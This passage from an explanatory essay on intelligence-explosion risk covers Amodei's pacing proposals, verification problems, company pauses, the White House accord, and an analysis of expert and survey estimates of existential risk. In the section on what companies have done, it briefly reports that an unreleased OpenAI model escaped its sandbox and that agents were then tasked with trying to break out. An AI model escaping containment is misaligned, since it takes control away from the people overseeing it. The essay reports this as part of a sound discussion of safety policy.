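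Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers use the time to improve alignment. If AI would reach such a level in a year at its present speed, gaining one extra year would require halving that speed, and gaining two would require cutting it to a third.

In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists Anthropic's voluntary steps. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi says that Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum, but considers even Anthropic's best practice "woefully inadequate". Others want a more formal commitment. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new campaign called Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

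### Competition, verification and the cost of delay

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. *Pacing the Frontier* gives this as a reason for coordination, but agreements between competitors can break the law, and Amodei accepts that some of his proposals would need government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for the race to slow down. A limit on everybody's progress could protect Anthropic's lead. That is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, but it doesn't show that a limit is unnecessary.

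Companies may also disagree about what slowing down means. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds competing models, endorsed Amodei's call. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them might prevent misuse by customers, but it would not interrupt self-improvement, which depends on the models a company uses internally. It could also make an explosion harder to notice, because the public would see only older systems.

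Rivalry between states is a similar problem on a larger scale. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance. It is difficult to ask a country to slow down voluntarily while trying to keep it behind. But if American companies are well ahead, as Alberto believes, they could slow down somewhat without losing their lead.

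Any agreement would also need a way to detect cheating. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a software intelligence explosion would run on chips already in use. From outside, a data centre doing automated research might look much like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to find out what the chips were doing without learning the company's secrets. The letter's signatories say that the tools for pacing the whole frontier don't yet exist, and Chan and colleagues want governments to fund work on verification. Until that work succeeds, a country that kept an agreement could not be confident that its rivals were keeping it.

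Delay could also harm people, since AI might bring cures for diseases sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still favours slowing down because he thinks the extra time would make a disaster much less likely. The objection is stronger against a long delay that researchers do not use to reduce the risk than against a pause of a few weeks while a company repairs a known fault.

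### What companies and the United States government have done

The pauses so far have been short. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where it was meant to stay. OpenAI paused again after the September incident and spent the time strengthening its defences, partly by having teams of agents try to break out. Anthropic reported in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

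These pauses show that companies can stop valuable work when they find a specific fault in their own systems. They don't show that a company would stop because its research was going too well, which an intelligence explosion might require.

The United States government has rejected a general slowdown. Alberto quotes President Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration has repeatedly refused calls for sweeping federal legislation and prefers the industry to police itself. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord. They promised to monitor their models during training and use, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board committees review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and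 none of these measures limits how fast AI may improve.

The government has relied on more than promises. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies, and a White House task force is considering how to use existing liability laws against them. But these laws mostly deal with harm after it has happened, so they are poorly suited to a danger that might become irreversible.

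On 3 December, officials met the accord's signatories to set dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditor deadline is 93 days after the signing. If AI were advancing at ten times its ordinary pace, the companies could make two and a half years' worth of ordinary progress before the auditor began work.

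## How likely is an existential catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and how good are the estimates?

An estimate of existential risk from AI depends on at least three judgements: how likely an intelligence explosion is, how likely a catastrophe would be if one happened, and how likely a catastrophe would be if none did. Let E be an intelligence explosion and C an existential catastrophe caused by AI, both before some fixed date such as 2100. Then

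P(C) = P(E) × P(C if E) + P(no E) × P(C if no E).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intelligence explosion has a 30% chance of happening, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% with an explosion and 5% without one. The total risk is then 6% + 3.5%, or 9.5%. If a critic such as Thorstad persuades us that an explosion is ten times less likely, its chance falls to 3% and the total risk becomes 0.6% + 4.85%, or about 5.5%, which is a drop of less than half.

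The result depends heavily on the last of the three numbers. Someone who thinks people would almost certainly cope with gradual dangers might put it at 0.005 instead of 0.05. With that value, the same drop in the chance of an explosion lowers the total from about 6.4% to 1.1%. So unless one also has grounds for thinking that AI would be safe without a singularity, it is a mistake to rest the whole case for existential risk on the singularity, or to think that refuting the singularity rules out the danger.

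The calculation also assumes that the other two numbers stay the same when the chance of an explosion changes. That is reasonable if the chance changes because of a new argument about research bottlenecks, but less so if it changes because of a law that slows AI companies down, since such a law might make a catastrophe less likely whether or not an explosion happens.

### What AI researchers answer

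AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks them to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning roughly that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% probability between five outcomes for its overall impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. Since 2022 it has also asked directly about extinction. The table combines figures from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) with figures for the latest round from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

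| Date | What people gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An extremely bad long-run impact, "e.g. human extinction" | 559 | 5% | 48% |
| October 2023 | The same | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| October 2023 | AI advances causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| October 2023 | The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
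| October 2023 | The same outcome from AI advances, within a hundred years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| December 2024 | The three extinction questions together | 1,489 | 10% | 51% |

For the latest round of its survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it should not have contacted. It published the results in September 2026, but the answers date from December 2024, before any of the evidence that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Staff of the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

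Opinion on the general extinction question probably changed only slightly between the last two rounds, although the median doubled from 5% to 10%. People tend to answer in round numbers, and nearly half of the researchers had already said 10% or more in 2023, so a shift by about one researcher in twenty was enough to double the median. The mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

These surveys cover only the total risk, so they don't show how much of it researchers attribute to an intelligence explosion. One researcher might put the chance of an explosion at 50%, with a 19% chance of catastrophe if it happens and 1% if it doesn't. Another might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% whether or not there is an explosion. Both would answer 10%. If they learned that an explosion was impossible, the first would lower the estimate to 1%, while the second would stay at 10%.

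Researchers' estimates of the risk also do not determine what they want done about it. When AI Impacts asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster pace than the present one and 34% chose a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Opinion may have changed in two years, but people may also answer differently when asked about policy rather than what would make them optimistic.

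### Specialists and superforecasters

In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median estimate was 0.38% among 88 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. The confidence interval for the AI experts' median ran from 0.49% to 10%, a twentyfold range.

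Quoting only one of these figures is misleading. For example, IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports the tournament's risk estimate of about 3% but omits the much lower estimate from the people with the best forecasting records.

It isn't clear whether superforecasters or AI experts deserve more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers were known within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. AI experts know the technology better, but training models is a different skill from judging how governments, armies and companies would use them.

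Forecasters' track record on AI progress offers a partial check on their estimates. In the AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier every time, from 2061 in the 2016 round to 2059, 2047 and then 2042. Good forecasters should revise their dates in both directions, so a run of revisions in one direction suggests that the earlier forecasts were too late. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) similarly reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel substantially underestimates progress. Yet in the institute's survey of April and May 2026, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert still expected human-level AI only in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it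 arrives this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI must outdo a top professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Forecasters who underestimated progress have some reason to raise their estimates of risk, because faster progress leaves less time for safety work. But someone could be quite wrong about when powerful AI will arrive and still be right that people will keep control of it.

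Waiting to see whether AI causes extinction wouldn't help much either. If AI wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to compare the estimates. If it has not done so by 2100, people will have learned almost nothing about which estimate was better, because the superforecasters gave that outcome a probability of 99.6% and the AI experts gave it 97%.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is a better source on the explosion itself. It reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, held in August and September 2025 and lasting 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies and another four used to. Nine were academics, and the other five came from other firms and non-profit organisations.

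Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other danger worse by speeding up all capabilities at once. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that regulation and human understanding would fall behind. Only two researchers clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 interviews contained doubts about explosive growth, mostly because of technical limits such as a shortage of computing power. Many of the researchers therefore took the risk seriously while being unsure that an intelligence explosion would happen.

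Academics were more sceptical than company staff. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their work through gradual improvements, whereas academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough. One doctoral student doubted that language models could have truly new ideas, since even experts can't tell beforehand which ideas will change a field.

The two groups also work in very different environments. Staff at the companies said they regularly discussed recursive self-improvement and their leaders encouraged it. One academic said anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers have relevant evidence, having watched several confident predictions of failure turn out wrong. But believers are more likely to join these companies, and a company that needs investors has a reason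 to exaggerate what its systems will soon do. Academics face opposite pressures, because reviewers reward criticism and AI has a long history of broken promises.

The interviews by Field and colleagues are good evidence of the reasons researchers give, but the figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence of the proportion of all AI researchers who would agree, and it is not an estimate of probability. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion" and ten through professional contacts and recommendations, and they don't claim to have measured a consensus. They also used Claude to sort the transcripts into categories for their charts.

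### Personal judgements

Well-known researchers have given much higher numbers than the median survey respondent. These are personal judgements, as the researchers themselves often say. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, told a conference in 2026 that his estimate was intuitive rather than based on a formal model, NDTV Profit reports. Geoffrey Hinton said "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considers his own figure absurdly high, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports. The table also includes estimates from CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* and from a newspaper poll of 50 Nordic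 researchers and experts in Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None stated | At least 10% |
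| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | Extinction or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation | None stated | About one in three |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Human extinction | None stated | About half |
| Max Tegmark, MIT | People lose control, if the race to build superintelligent robots goes unchecked | The next few decades | "Way above 50%" |
| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University | Extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control | By 2050 | 60% to 80% |

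Averaging these numbers would make no sense. Tegmark's depends on a condition that he hopes people will prevent, and losing control need not mean extinction. Turner includes outcomes that Hubinger leaves out. The list is also a poor sample of expert opinion, since journalists seldom report low estimates, such as 0.1%. Nanda's and Irving's figures come from filmed interviews by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, which found its speakers through its own contacts and admits that they are unrepresentative. Some people give no number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Christiano, for instance, now sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

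Sceptics often reject a premise of the argument instead of estimating a probability. Klainerman doubts that machines can keep improving themselves without people, and calls it irresponsible to predict that AI will soon kill everyone. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near matching people's general abilities. In the Nordic poll, some respondents thought the evidence for a catastrophe was very weak, and others thought nobody knew enough to give an estimate.

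*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) is the most systematic rejection. El Louadi argues that people should be more sceptical because, sixty years after Good, nobody has observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness in a machine or misalignment that resists correction. He also thinks that talk of extinction distracts from surveillance, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

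The sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weaker evidence than they look, because for most of that time no machine could do AI research. Only the last few years provide a test, and his evidence stops in November 2025, before METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. One of his charts shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, shrinking from 16.1 points to 3.6 while research spending grew, but gains must shrink as scores approach 100%. His claim that people have supplied the important new designs is stronger, and METR's interviews at Anthropic give it some support. That is a reason to think an explosion in the next few years is less likely, but it does much less to reduce the risk from concentrated power, which he regards as already real.

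### Who answers, and what they think the question means

People who care about a danger are more likely to attend events and answer questions about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members gave extinction or severe disempowerment an average probability of 50.5%. AI researchers asked a very similar question had given an average of 16.2%.

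In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues that this problem does not explain her results. The invitations didn't mention risk, about 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, and people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is good evidence that the result didn't come from a few activists, but it can't rule out a milder bias, because nine out of ten people invited in 2024 did not reply. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more had been twice as likely to reply as the rest, the 51% among respondents would correspond to only 34% of those invited, though that would still be a third of the field.

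*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. These researchers might expect powerful AI sooner, and so give higher estimates of both its benefits and its dangers.

The wording of a question matters at least as much. In 2023, the average probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 9% when it was one of five outcomes that had to add up to 100%, but 16.2% when people estimated only the chance of extinction or disempowerment, even though the first category is, if anything, broader. The median was also higher for a catastrophe caused by loss of control than for one caused by AI in any way, although the second includes the first and so can't be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was necessarily inconsistent, but the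 comparison shows how rough the answers are. Questions about dates have the same problem. In the 2024 round, the median date for machines that can do every task was 2042, and the median date for the automation of every occupation was 2098.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking about extinction in this way already promotes the idea. The objection has some force, because people who have never considered the question may pick 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely", when one in a million would be closer to what they believe. By contrast, when a survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. The two results are compatible, since someone can think that a disaster has a 5% chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

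Headlines about "catastrophe" need similar care, because the word can include events from which humanity would recover. IDM reports that in a 2026 study by researchers at MIT, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, so a single very costly cyberattack could qualify.

More answers don't necessarily provide more evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models learned from human writing, which includes many discussions of these surveys, so the paper rightly does not treat their answers as independent judgements.

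### No reference class

An insurer estimates the chance of a house fire by counting fires among similar houses. Those houses are a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to base an estimate on. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, so forecasters have to choose a looser comparison, and their estimates depend largely on which one they choose.

If we treat AI as one more powerful technology, we can estimate its risk from the record of earlier ones, none of which has caused an existential catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance of failure in the next case at 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. The risk is about 4.5% if we count twenty earlier technologies and about 0.5% if we count two hundred, and we can't determine from the history of technology which count is right. The record is also biased, because nobody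 would be alive to examine it if a technology had killed everyone. Someone who compares AI to the arrival of a more capable species will get a far higher estimate, since *Homo sapiens* is the only human species left.

Breaking the problem into steps, as Carlsmith does, makes the disagreements easier to see but does not supply the missing data. If each of his six premises had a 60% chance, given the ones before it, the probability that all six are true would be about 5%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%. Few people could say confidently whether they would give a premise a 60% or a 70% chance, yet that difference more than doubles the answer. The method of combining opinions also affects the estimate. If one expert says 0.1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is about 25%, but the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer when estimates differ by large factors, is about 2%.

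For these reasons, a single figure such as 10% implies more precision than anyone has. The disagreement is more informative, because well-informed people who have thought about the question give answers from well under 1% to more than 50%, and no available evidence rules out most of that range.

### Should small probabilities of vast losses guide action?

With about eight billion people alive, the superforecasters' 0.38% chance that everyone will die amounts to about 30 million expected deaths. Governments prepare for pandemics on that scale, so people can take even this small a chance seriously without an unusual moral theory or any concern for distant generations.

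The philosophical difficulty arises when the probabilities are much smaller and the stakes much larger. On Bostrom's figure of ten million billion possible future lives on Earth, lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten billion would save a million lives on average. A government that maximized expected lives saved would therefore choose a project with a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing extinction over one certain to save 900,000 people. Philosophers call this willingness to follow expected value even when the chance of success is tiny "fanaticism", and many think the reasoning must be wrong somewhere.

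Ignoring every probability below some threshold, say one in a million, is a poor response because it can mean ignoring a serious risk. A danger with a 1% chance of destroying humanity over a century has only about a one in 3.7 million chance of doing so on any given day, so a person who applied the threshold daily would ignore it for the whole century. A better response is that nobody can estimate such tiny changes in risk, just as nobody can estimate the distant effects of helping somebody across the road. An action meant to lower the risk by one in ten billion might just as easily raise it, for example by slowing a careful company and helping a careless one.

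Neither response is a reason to ignore AI risk as a whole, because most of the estimates above are far from tiny. One person's contribution may still be tiny. If ten thousand people together cut the risk by one percentage point, each person's share is one in a million. Acting on a chance that small is no more fanatical than voting, since there is good reason to think the group can make a difference.

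Poor estimates do the most harm in large decisions. Requiring companies to report incidents is inexpensive and could be worthwhile whether the risk is 1% or 20%. A ten-year delay in advanced AI is harder to judge. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of the about 60 million deaths each year, the delay would lead to 60 million deaths that could have been prevented. If the delay cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point, it would save 80 million of the people alive today on average, but if it cut the risk by only half a point, it would save 40 million. For anyone who counts only existing people, the decision would depend on half a percentage point, and no survey or model can measure the risk that precisely.
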